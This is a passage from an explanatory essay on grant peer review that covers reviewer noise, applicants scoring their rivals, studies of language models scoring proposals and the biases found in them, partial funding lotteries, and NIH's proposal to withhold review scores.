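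Distributed review removes these pressures. The applicants in the trial scored alone and never saw anyone else's scores, so they had no senior colleague to defer to and no opening score to stay close to. Their scores still differed widely, which must have had other causes. Differences in how harshly or generously reviewers scored overall accounted for 20.0 per cent of the variation, while differences between proposals accounted for only 8.9 per cent. The remaining 71 per cent mixes reviewers' reactions to particular proposals with passing influences such as mood.

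Differences in harshness, or level noise, matter because each applicant scores only four or five proposals, so a harsh applicant lowers the scores of those few and not the rest.

A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.089, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of the ten reviews each proposal received has a reliability of about 0.49. That is roughly what the Kavli Trust gets from three reviewers. Reaching 0.75 would take 31 reviewers. Among the scores the foundation kept after dropping the highest and lowest, proposals accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation and reviewers for 9 per cent. This suggests that dropping extreme scores helps, but doing so makes any set of scores look more alike, even when the outlying reviewer was right.

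Tom Stafford, a psychologist who worked on the evaluation, argues that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking. He suspects in *Distributed Peer Review* that reviewers apply different standards, with some looking for good methods and others for possible impact. That is plausible, but the average of enough independent reviews would still settle on the average opinion of everyone who might have reviewed. The trial suggests only that this would take far more reviewers than a funder could recruit, and the result could still be biased.

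Astronomers have much more experience with the method. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, began replacing its panels in 2021 and now uses distributed review for nearly all of its roughly 1,700 proposals a year. A member of each applying team ranks ten proposals from best to worst. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, found that two reviewers who ranked the same pair of proposals put them in the same order 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Reviewers on ALMA's old panels agreed about as often before their meetings, and 63 to 71 per cent of the time afterwards. Under distributed review, about a quarter of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another.

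Abolishing the meeting did not remove differences between groups of applicants either. Proposals from North America and Europe ranked above average under both systems, and those from Chile and East Asia ranked below average, although East Asian proposals have done better in recent years. Men and women did about equally well under both. The regional differences were already present in panel members' separate scores, so they did not originate in discussion. The gap between Black and white applicants at NIH also appears before panels meet. The regional differences may reflect merit or a prejudice that reviewers share, and a funder cannot find out which by adding reviewers.

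The most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage at ALMA, but the observatory also began hiding applicants' names. Carpenter and Corvillón note that the decline started when ALMA first obscured who led each proposal, two years before the main switch to distributed review.

Reviewers may agree more when a call for proposals is narrow. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, tried distributed review on fellowships for studying how AI is changing science. *A year in metascience (2025)* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. That implies about 0.18 for one reviewer, twice the Volkswagen figure. The applicants had more in common than those in the Volkswagen trial, but the proposals may also have varied more in quality, which would raise the correlation by itself.

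The clearest gain for funders is speed. The fellowship trial reached decisions 53 to 65 per cent faster than a typical call, and the Volkswagen applicants finished in about six weeks, compared with 13 or 14 for the panel process. The applicants spent more hours in total, 1,763 compared with 279 for the panel process, but the median applicant spent only four hours, while the median panellist spent almost ten.

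### Scoring one's rivals

An applicant who scores competing proposals has a reason to mark them down. Conflict-of-interest rules normally exclude such applicants, but distributed review uses them as reviewers.

A large competition weakens the temptation for applicants to mark down their rivals. Each Volkswagen reviewer saw four or five of the 139 rival proposals. On average, these four or five included only 0.3 of the ten eventual winners, so most unfair scores would have hurt proposals that were going to lose anyway. An applicant who did knock out a winner would gain only if their own proposal was next in line.

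Dropping the lowest score limits the damage but does not prevent it. Suppose a proposal deserves the ten scores 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Without the 4 and the 9, the average is 6.25. If a rival gives a 1 instead of an honest 7, the foundation drops the 1 but must now count the 4, and the average falls to 5.88. A plain average of all ten would have fallen further, from 6.3 to 5.7. Still, a loss of nearly 0.4 can matter close to the funding line.

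A few applicants in the trial consistently gave scores well below the average for the proposals they read, and dropping the extreme scores removed most of these low ones. Harsh but honest reviewers would produce the same pattern as cheats. Stafford found no sign of strategic scoring and points out that reviewers often gave their rivals top marks. He thinks cheating requires a willingness to cheat, a system that rewards it, and knowledge of how to score for one's own benefit without being caught, and that the applicants lacked this knowledge.

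*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes a 2013 trial in which the US National Science Foundation asked each applicant to rank seven other proposals. To encourage honesty, the foundation let applicants move up by as many as two places if their ranking agreed with the overall one. This penalizes anyone who marks down a proposal that everybody else admires. It also gives reviewers a reason to guess the popular opinion instead of stating their own. That would bring back conformity even without a meeting, and unusual proposals would probably suffer most.

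UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, tries to remove the incentive instead. Under the rules for its funding call *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), which uses distributed review, UKRI divides the proposals into two pools, and applicants in one pool review only proposals from the other. A reviewer's scores then cannot affect the ranking of the reviewer's own proposal, as long as each pool is ranked separately. If the pools were merged into one ranking, a reviewer could still gain by marking down the other pool. But with separate rankings, a good proposal may miss out because it was placed in the stronger pool. The Volkswagen Foundation decided against pools because its proposals were so varied that splitting them would have made suitable reviewers hard to find.

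UKRI also makes sure that no two applicants review each other and that nobody reviews a proposal from their own institution. Moderators can exclude reviews, and UKRI may reject the proposal of anyone who gives low scores without justifying them. These rules guard against cheating better than against ordinary bias. Reviewers see who the applicants are, because UKRI's software cannot hide names. UKRI looks for obvious conflicts of interest itself, but otherwise asks reviewers to declare one only if they feel unable to be objective. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that many people with a conflict will still feel able to be objective.

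### How well language models predict reviewers' scores

Language models have no proposals of their own in the competition. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,267 proposals submitted in 2023 to UKRI's research councils for the social sciences and for engineering and the physical sciences. To keep the proposals confidential, the team had to run the models on a computer cut off from the internet, so they used small and medium-sized models that anyone can download.

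Thelwall and colleagues gave each model the funder's criteria and the parts of the proposal that set out its aims and methods. They asked for each score up to ten times, varying the wording slightly, and averaged the answers. The models' scores were too high and too bunched together to use directly, so they compared rankings instead. In the largest call, reviewers' average scores had a mean of 4.09 and a standard deviation of 0.83, while those of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the best of the six models, had a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

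| Average rank correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One outside reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| One panellist | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.26 with the average score from a proposal's outside reviewers. If that average is correct, a funder using the model would pick the better of two proposals 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

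The model's correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer is poor, but another reviewer isn't much better. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, each correlates at about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with the opinion that a very large group of reviewers would reach. By the same reasoning, the model correlates with that opinion at about 0.39 (0.19 / 0.49).

The wider gap for panellists is harder to interpret. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists use the scale more consistently than occasional reviewers. But UKRI's panellists see the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement with each other must come from having read the same reviews.

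The models' input also left out the sections on the team, the budget and ethics. The models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so these correlations do not show the limit of what software can do. A higher correlation would not necessarily mean better judgement, because a model that imitated reviewers perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices.

### Names, universities and confident prose

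Researchers can test a model for bias more thoroughly than they can test a person, because they can give it the same text thousands of times without earlier readings affecting later ones. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review ten published papers under 40 invented names at four universities. In every field, the same papers received lower quality scores when attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, than when attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effects on recommendations to reject a paper were smaller and mostly uncertain, although papers attributed to women at the less prestigious universities fared worse on both measures.

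Hiding names may not be enough to prevent this. Before the experiment, the model correctly identified from the text alone who had written six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data included earlier drafts and news reports. The researchers had to reword titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

Other tests of prestige bias have had mixed results. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling two models that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by an average of 0.25 points, and a low-prestige label lowered it by 0.72. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two other models gave almost identical scores whatever the label. One averaged 7.44 for prestigious authors and 7.38 for the others. A funder therefore cannot know whether a model is biased without testing the version it plans to use.

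A model can also produce unequal scores without seeing any names. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (Kousha, 2026) reports ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 British journal articles with the authors hidden. Articles whose first author was a man scored slightly higher in most fields, and the gap was often larger than in Britain's national research assessment. The complexity of the abstracts did not explain the gap. Differences in topic, method or actual quality might, so the result warrants further study but does not prove bias.

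Style has a clearer effect. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had one model rewrite 504 machine-learning papers to sound more or less confident while keeping the same content, and asked six other models to review them. The reviewers, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistently preferred the confident versions. Their reviews differed much less between versions written with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native and non-native English speakers, and the effect varied from model to model.

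The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions such as "appears" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. So many hedges may change what a paper claims as well as how it sounds. The hesitant versions scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency, though their scores improved once the researchers removed the hedges. Human reviewers also respond to style, according to earlier studies that Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite, but an applicant can keep testing the wording on a model until it earns a better score.

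Two other findings should worry a funder that wants new ideas. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites evidence that models may give higher scores to more predictable texts. Nobody has tested this on grant proposals, but a novel proposal ought to be less predictable than a routine one. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models preferred options that a language model had written up. If that holds for grants, applicants who write their own proposals would be disadvantaged.

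### One judge for every proposal

Using a single model to score every proposal eliminates the noise that comes from assigning applicants to different reviewers, and averaging repeated runs reduces the variation from one occasion to another. However, the model's particular preferences remain, and they do more harm when it is the only judge.

Suppose that half of all reviewers add half a point for confident prose and the other half, who find it boastful, take half a point off. If reviewers are assigned at random, their tastes add noise to the scores. Some confident proposals gain and others lose, the effects partly cancel out when several reviewers score the same proposal, and confident applicants as a group gain nothing. If one judge of either type scores the whole competition instead, that judge's taste becomes a bias, because it moves every confident proposal by half a point in the same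 direction.

The formula for averaging two reviewers' scores extends to k scores. With σ² as the variance of one error and ρ as the correlation between any two, the error of the average has variance

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If ten reviewers' errors are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²/10. If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), it is still σ², however many scores the funder collects. Asking one model ten times is close to this second case for errors that come from the model itself rather than from randomness in a particular answer.

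The model would produce nearly the same ranking each time, which would satisfy a funder that checked only for consistency. The funder could use several models instead, but they may share errors. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had six models score 142 applications from the Swedish competition that Wennerås and Wold made famous. The models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other on average, but at only 0.22 with the experts' scores.

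This is weak evidence of shared error. The models all read the same text without the applicants' personal details, while the experts knew whom they were judging. Averaging five answers from each model also removed some of the noise from its scores. But the models ranked the applications about as well from titles and summaries as from the full text, so Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses from patterns rather than real evaluations. Models trained on similar writing could easily learn the same patterns.

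When panels vary, an unusual proposal that one panel rejects has a second chance with another. If several funders relied on the same model, the proposal would meet the same objection at each of them.

On the other hand, a single model's bias is easier to find and correct than a panel's. A funder could submit thousands of altered copies of old proposals to a model, measure how much a famous university or a confident tone adds to the score, and change the instructions or adjust the result. It could not run that test on a panel that meets for two days and then disperses.

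### What funders allow

Under UKRI's rules of August 2026, reviewers may use generative AI only to polish the language of their reviews. They may not enter any part of a proposal into such a tool or have it summarise or evaluate the content. They also may not speculate about whether the applicant used generative AI.

Under measures that took effect in October 2026, UKRI will use distributed review more often and explore AI-assisted assessment. It will start with a trial that compares a model's conclusions about past proposals with UKRI's own decisions. UKRI says that human judgement will remain central. The trial carries no risk for applicants, but agreement with past decisions is a doubtful measure of success because those decisions depended so much on who the reviewers were. UKRI would learn more if it also altered the names, institutions and style in the old proposals and checked whether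 the model's scores changed.

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses language models to screen live applications. Thelwall and colleagues report that the models pick out proposals that look unlikely to succeed, which people then check quickly. Sandström and Thelwall add that the foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if two human experts also judge it weak, and that the procedure has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed.

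This arrangement has the model identify weak proposals, the task on which reviewers agree most, and lets either expert overrule it. How well it protects good proposals depends on the experts' independence. If each judge wrongly calls a good proposal weak one time in five, and their errors are unrelated, all three will do so less than 1 per cent of the time. But experts who receive only the proposals the model marked as weak know its opinion before they read them. The foundation could hide that opinion by mixing in some proposals that the model scored well.

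## Choosing among close proposals by lottery or by officials

A funder that supports proposals in order of score needs a cutoff, whether the scores come from a panel, rival applicants or a language model. Proposals just above and below the cutoff usually have similar scores, and the difference is often smaller than the error in the scores.

Suppose that three reviewers score each proposal, and that scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of the three scores has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.58 × √2, or 0.82 points. If one proposal leads another by 0.2 points and the funder knows nothing else about them, the probability that the leader is really better is about 60 per cent. For the same lead to give a probability of 90 per cent, the funder would need more than 80 reviewers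 for each proposal. With a lead of 2 points, the probability is 99 per cent with only three reviewers, so a large difference in scores is still good evidence of which proposal is better.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis of how much chance affected the results of a real grant competition. Researchers repeatedly redrew the reviewers' scores at random. Of the 620 funded grants, 59 per cent lost their funding in some draws, and only 9 per cent of all 2,705 applications won funding in every draw.

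If scores can't separate the proposals near the funding line, some funders draw lots and others let their officials choose. In August 2026, NIH proposed to leave more of the choice to its officials.

### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, reviewers sort the proposals and the funder chooses among only some of them by lot. In the simplest kind, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws from the rest until the money runs out. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to do this. Others fund the best proposals outright and draw only from the middle group.

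A funder running this second kind of lottery has to decide which proposals are too close to separate. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has the most carefully worked-out method. After a discussion, each panel member votes electronically on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* explains that members see each other's votes only after everyone has voted. SNSF panel members may use the whole scale, whereas NIH panels vote within an announced range.

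Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the statistical model behind the ranking. It treats each vote as a sum:

vote = overall average + quality of the proposal + strictness or generosity of the member + error

From all the votes, the model estimates the probability that each proposal is better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the probabilities that each other proposal is better. Suppose that A is better than B with a probability of 0.6 and better than C with a probability of 0.9, and that B is better than C with a probability of 0.85. The expected ranks are then

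A: 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5

B: 1 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 1.75

C: 1 + 0.9 + 0.85 = 2.75

An ordinary ranking would put the three in first, second and third place. The expected ranks also show that A and B are close together and C is well behind.

The foundation sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50 per cent probability of containing its true rank. A proposal is funded if its whole range is better than the line and rejected if its whole range is worse. Proposals whose ranges include the line enter a lottery, unless there is enough money to fund them all.

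Heyard and colleagues tried the method on 79 fellowship proposals that five Swiss panels had discussed in 2020. There was money for 32. In three panels, the proposals near the funding line were far enough apart that no draw was needed. In each of the other two, four proposals competed for the last two grants. The method would therefore have awarded 4 of the 32 grants by lottery.

That number is small partly because of the 50 per cent range, which Heyard and colleagues call a "political choice" that keeps the lottery small, since lotteries are controversial. A proposal whose range stops just short of the line still has nearly one chance in four of belonging on the other side. A funder that wanted to be more certain that one proposal was better than another would have to use wider ranges and use the lottery more often.

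A funder could benefit from the model even without holding a lottery. In simulations where the true order was known, its ranks had 14 per cent less squared error than a ranking by average score, because it adjusts for how strict or generous each member is.

The foundation rarely draws lots. According to *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021), it ranked 9 of 278 proposals by lot in one round, with an official drawing numbered capsules from a bowl. The responsible committee may also fund none of the tied proposals.

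### The edges of the draw

A lottery among the middle group replaces one sharp cutoff with two, one at each end of the group. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which eight proposals compete for two grants. The best wins outright, and the next two draw lots for the other grant. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by a point, that proposal joins the draw. Its chance jumps from zero to a third, and its two rivals' chances fall from a half to a third.

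When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss procedure to scores from two machine-learning conferences, a one-point change in a single review could change a paper's probability of selection by more than 0.3. They calculated the ranges more simply than the Swiss foundation does, so the foundation's own draws may be more stable. Still, small differences in score can matter a great deal for proposals at the edges of a lottery, even though the lottery is meant to stop such differences from mattering.

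Their solution is to let the chance of winning rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + constant

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The funder chooses the constant so that the chances add up to the number of grants. Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are two grants. With a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, their chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A flatter slope would make each point a reviewer gives matter less, but would give weak proposals a better chance. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet tested the method in a live competition.

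### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery to award its £10,000 research grants in 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws the winners at random from the roughly 60 per cent that pass. Applications rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

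Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes for comparison, which helps separate the effect of the lottery from a general rise in applications. They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy.

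The table shows how the shares changed after the lottery began. The first two rows are the Academy's figures, and the third comes from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), which covers the first four rounds.

| | Share of applications | Share of awards |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
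| All non-white applicants | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% |

Asian applicants won more of the awards mainly because they made more of the applications. Their share of awards is still two percentage points below their share of applications. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that he had not expected the lottery to change who applied. The success rate for non-white applicants as a whole also seems to have improved, from about 70 per cent of other applicants' rate to about 96 per cent. Because a fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, any remaining gap must come from luck or from the quality check. The Academy could find out which by comparing how often each group passes the check.

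Shah also said, on anecdotal evidence, that rejected applicants find the result easier to accept because they can tell their universities that they passed the quality test and lost the draw. The Academy reports that reviewers have less work, but does not give their hours. They have nearly twice as many applications to check, so the time per check would have to fall by almost half just to keep the total workload the same.

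After the Volkswagen Foundation introduced a partial lottery in 2017, the share of successful proposals submitted by women rose from one in six to one in four, in line with their share of applicants. Such before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same years.

### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

A lottery at the end of the process saves panels some argument, but by then every applicant has written a full proposal. A German foundation that supports university teaching therefore draws lots first. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 of the eligible ones and invited those applicants to submit full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects.

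Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost 4.2 million euros in working time, 68 per cent less than the 13.1 million that ordinary peer review would have cost. Most of the saving comes from having fewer full proposals to write, each of which took the applicant and collaborators about 72 hours, compared with 11 for an expression of interest. The 13.1 million figure is hypothetical, because it depends on how many applicants said they would have written a full proposal without the lottery.

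Women received 38 per cent of the grants in 2022 and about 47 per cent in each of the next two years, after the lottery began. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, which may have discouraged people with little time to spare, so it is a poor baseline for comparing a lottery with ordinary peer review. The increase in women's awards only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

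Fifty per cent of applicants preferred the lottery-first process and 48 per cent a conventional one. Most liked the reduced workload, but only 35 per cent thought the lottery-first process was fairer. Their doubts are understandable, since the lottery eliminated more than nine in ten eligible applicants before anyone had judged their ideas. It can be defended only as a way of saving time, not as a way of choosing among close proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods* reports that Denmark's Villum Foundation has nevertheless held a similar draw in its last two rounds, after rising interest pushed success rates down.

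### What a draw gives up

Scores near the funding line contain a little information, and a lottery discards it. In the worked example, a funder that always picks the higher-scoring proposal is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that draws lots is right 50 per cent of the time. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove more generally that if a funder knows how scores relate to quality, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a draw. This is because a draw gives the average result of several fixed choices, and an average can't be higher than the best of them.

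The proof counts against the usual defence of the Swiss method, because the foundation draws lots even though it has a model of how scores relate to quality. Goldberg and colleagues reply that funders shouldn't trust such models. Reviewers may use the scale in ways that no model captures, and nobody can check the model against the proposals' true quality. A funder might therefore prefer to guard against the worst case. If it always picks the higher-scoring proposal in a close pair and the scores are misleading, it picks the worse one every time, whereas a draw still picks the better one half the time.

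This reply will persuade only a funder that cares more about the worst case than about the average. A simpler reply is that drawing lots loses little expected quality. If one proposal leads by 0.2 points, picking it gains at most 0.2 points of expected quality over picking the other, so drawing lots between them loses at most 0.1. A shorter meeting may be worth that loss.

A lottery sacrifices more quality if the draw includes proposals that are not close. Wang examined 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference had rejected, and asked how best to choose a few more. Papers with the highest average scores later attracted more citations than papers drawn at random from all the rejections. Funders usually draw from a narrower group, so this result does not show how well their lotteries work. But it suggests that a two-step lottery with a low threshold discards information that a Swiss-style draw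 would keep.

Public confidence may also suffer. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving peer review less weight could damage trust in the system and frustrate researchers who want funding to follow merit. Surveys suggest that researchers accept some kinds of lottery. Wang cites one in which applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one, and another in which scientists rejected purely random funding but accepted it once reviewers had screened the proposals. However, people who apply to a lottery are more likely to approve of lotteries, and taxpayers have had little say.

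A lottery also leaves in place any bias in how reviewers decide who enters it. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally good, but prejudiced reviewers pass 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other. If the funder then picks one in three of those who pass at random, 20 per cent of the first group win and 15 per cent of the second, so the second group's chance is a quarter lower even though the draw is fair.

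A lottery can reduce the effect of a small bias in scoring. When a funder takes the top-scoring proposals, a bias of a fifth of a standard deviation can raise an applicant's chance of funding from 10 per cent to 14, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose the funder instead sets a threshold that half of the other applicants pass, then funds one in five of those who pass by lottery. The favoured applicant has a 58 per cent chance of passing and so an 11.6 per cent chance of funding, while the others still have 10 per cent. The lottery has removed more than half of the advantage. A lower threshold therefore discards more of the information in the scores but limits bias better, and a funder has to decide which concerns it more.

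### NIH's proposal to withhold scores

In notice NOT-OD-26-088, published on 14 August 2026, NIH treats the weakness of small score differences as a reason to rely more on officials. Panels would vote as they do now and NIH would still average the votes, but it would not release the average or the percentile, which shows how the score compares with those of other proposals. Instead, applicants, institute leaders and the staff who recommend grants would see one of three labels: "most competitive" (the top 25 per cent), "competitive" (the next 25 per cent) or "not discussed". They would still see the critiques and the assigned reviewers' criterion scores.

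NIH says scores have "imperfect discriminative ability" and currently receive too much emphasis. Without them, officials would have to read the comments and could give more weight to health priorities, the workforce and the balance of the portfolio. NIH adds that the US National Science Foundation and other major funders already work this way.

The argument about small differences is correct, but the categories would hide large differences too. An official could not tell from the category whether a proposal ranked in the top 1 per cent or just inside the top 25. Two almost identical proposals on either side of the 25 per cent line would be put in different categories. The Swiss foundation tells applicants only which fifth of the ranking they fell into, but it uses every vote when it decides what to fund.

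Officials would have to choose among many proposals. DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous scientist who reviews for NIH, reports in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that the overall success rate fell from about 20 per cent to about 13 per cent in the 2025 financial year. If the rate stays there, the top category alone will contain nearly twice as many proposals as NIH can fund.

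Current rules already give officials more discretion than usual, because they can also fund proposals from the middle third, which panels do not discuss. To save time, NIH has replaced the paragraphs summarising each discussion with one sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score. Officials therefore have less detail about the discussion when they are asked to rely on the panel's comments instead of its scores.

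*NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (2026), a news item on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website, reports fears about transparency and political interference under the proposal. In *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, the Open Research Funders Group objects that NIH has not explained how officials would weigh or document their other reasons. It wants NIH to publish its evidence and run a pilot first. It also suggests reporting how uncertain each score is and experimenting with partial lotteries, which would address the same problem without hiding the scores.

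DrugMonkey expects reviewers to adapt if officials no longer fund proposals by score, perhaps by writing critiques in whatever language they think officials want to hear. The blogger also suspects that officials already chose this way in 2026. Some strong proposals had gone unfunded while apparently weaker ones were funded, though the blogger did not know their final scores.

The comment period closed on 13 October 2026, and NIH has promised to publish an analysis of the comments. In early November, DrugMonkey and the Open Research Funders Group still described the changes as a proposal.

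### How well do officials choose?

Wang reviews the few studies of officials who depart from the ranking. At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, programme directors choose projects without being bound by a panel's decision. They tend to pick proposals that divided the reviewers or that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance, although short-term results may be a poor test of ambitious research.

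NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute once used extra government money to fund 165 grants that had ranked below its usual funding line. These grants had about as much citation impact per million dollars as 458 grants from above the line. The comparison is not exact because the lower-ranked grants were shorter and smaller, and the lack of a clear difference does not prove that the two sets were equally good.

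Neither study shows that officials have any insight into which proposals will succeed. If scores near the line contain little information, grants from just below it should do about as well as grants from just above it, however they are selected. A lottery might have produced the same results. To show that officials choose better than a lottery, a study would have to compare their choices with a random draw from the same proposals.

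Some funders instead let a reviewer depart from the ranking. With a "golden ticket", one reviewer can secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang tested the reasoning behind this on the rejected ICLR papers by looking for those with one unusually enthusiastic score. If the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers, those with the best average scores would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone enthusiast, which did about as well as papers drawn at random. A reviewer with only one golden ticket will think harder about using it than about giving a high score, but the result gives little support to the idea that one reviewer's enthusiasm can identify good work that the average score misses.

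### Swapping the applicant and swapping the panel

Once proposals are in a draw, the applicant's name makes no difference, so that stage passes the first test of neutrality. It fails the second test, which is whether another panel would have made the same decision, because even the same panel could get different winners if it drew again. Another panel might also have put a proposal in a different group. The decision remains noisy, but the funder admits this and can tell applicants the odds.

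Officials can't be relied on to pass either test, because they usually know who the applicant is and another official might choose differently. If one official makes all the decisions in a field, that person's tastes become a bias, just as a single language model's tendencies would. Officials may also have good reasons that are unrelated to merit, such as not wanting to fund five projects on the same question, but decisions made for those reasons aren't neutral.

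Records make it possible to check for bias. Researchers needed NIH's percentiles to show that its leaders had funded Black and white scientists at similar rates when their applications fell between the 15th and 24th percentiles. Under its proposal, NIH would still have the percentiles, but the officials choosing which applications to fund would not, nor would applicants who wanted to challenge a decision.

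In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), Wang, Spinde and colleagues write about computer-science conferences, but their principles apply here by analogy. They argue that nobody can verify a judgement of novelty or importance when the decision is made, so institutions should limit the power of any single judgement. In their view, the person who writes a critique should not be the only one to turn it into a decision, someone independent should check judgements that matter, and those judgements should stay open to challenge. NIH's proposal fits the first principle, since reviewers write the critiques and officials decide, but it contains no independent check on the officials. Swiss applicants can challenge a rejection in a federal court.

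A lottery also lets a funder measure what its grants achieve, because winners and losers differ only by chance. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the New Zealand scheme this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. That design measures the effect of funding, not whether a lottery chooses better than a committee. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* sketches a trial in a British health programme that would test this. A lottery would decide some of the proposals that outside reviewers rate as fundable, and a committee would decide the rest. Researchers would then compare how much patients benefited from each set of projects. Adding a third group in which officials choose would also test NIH's idea.
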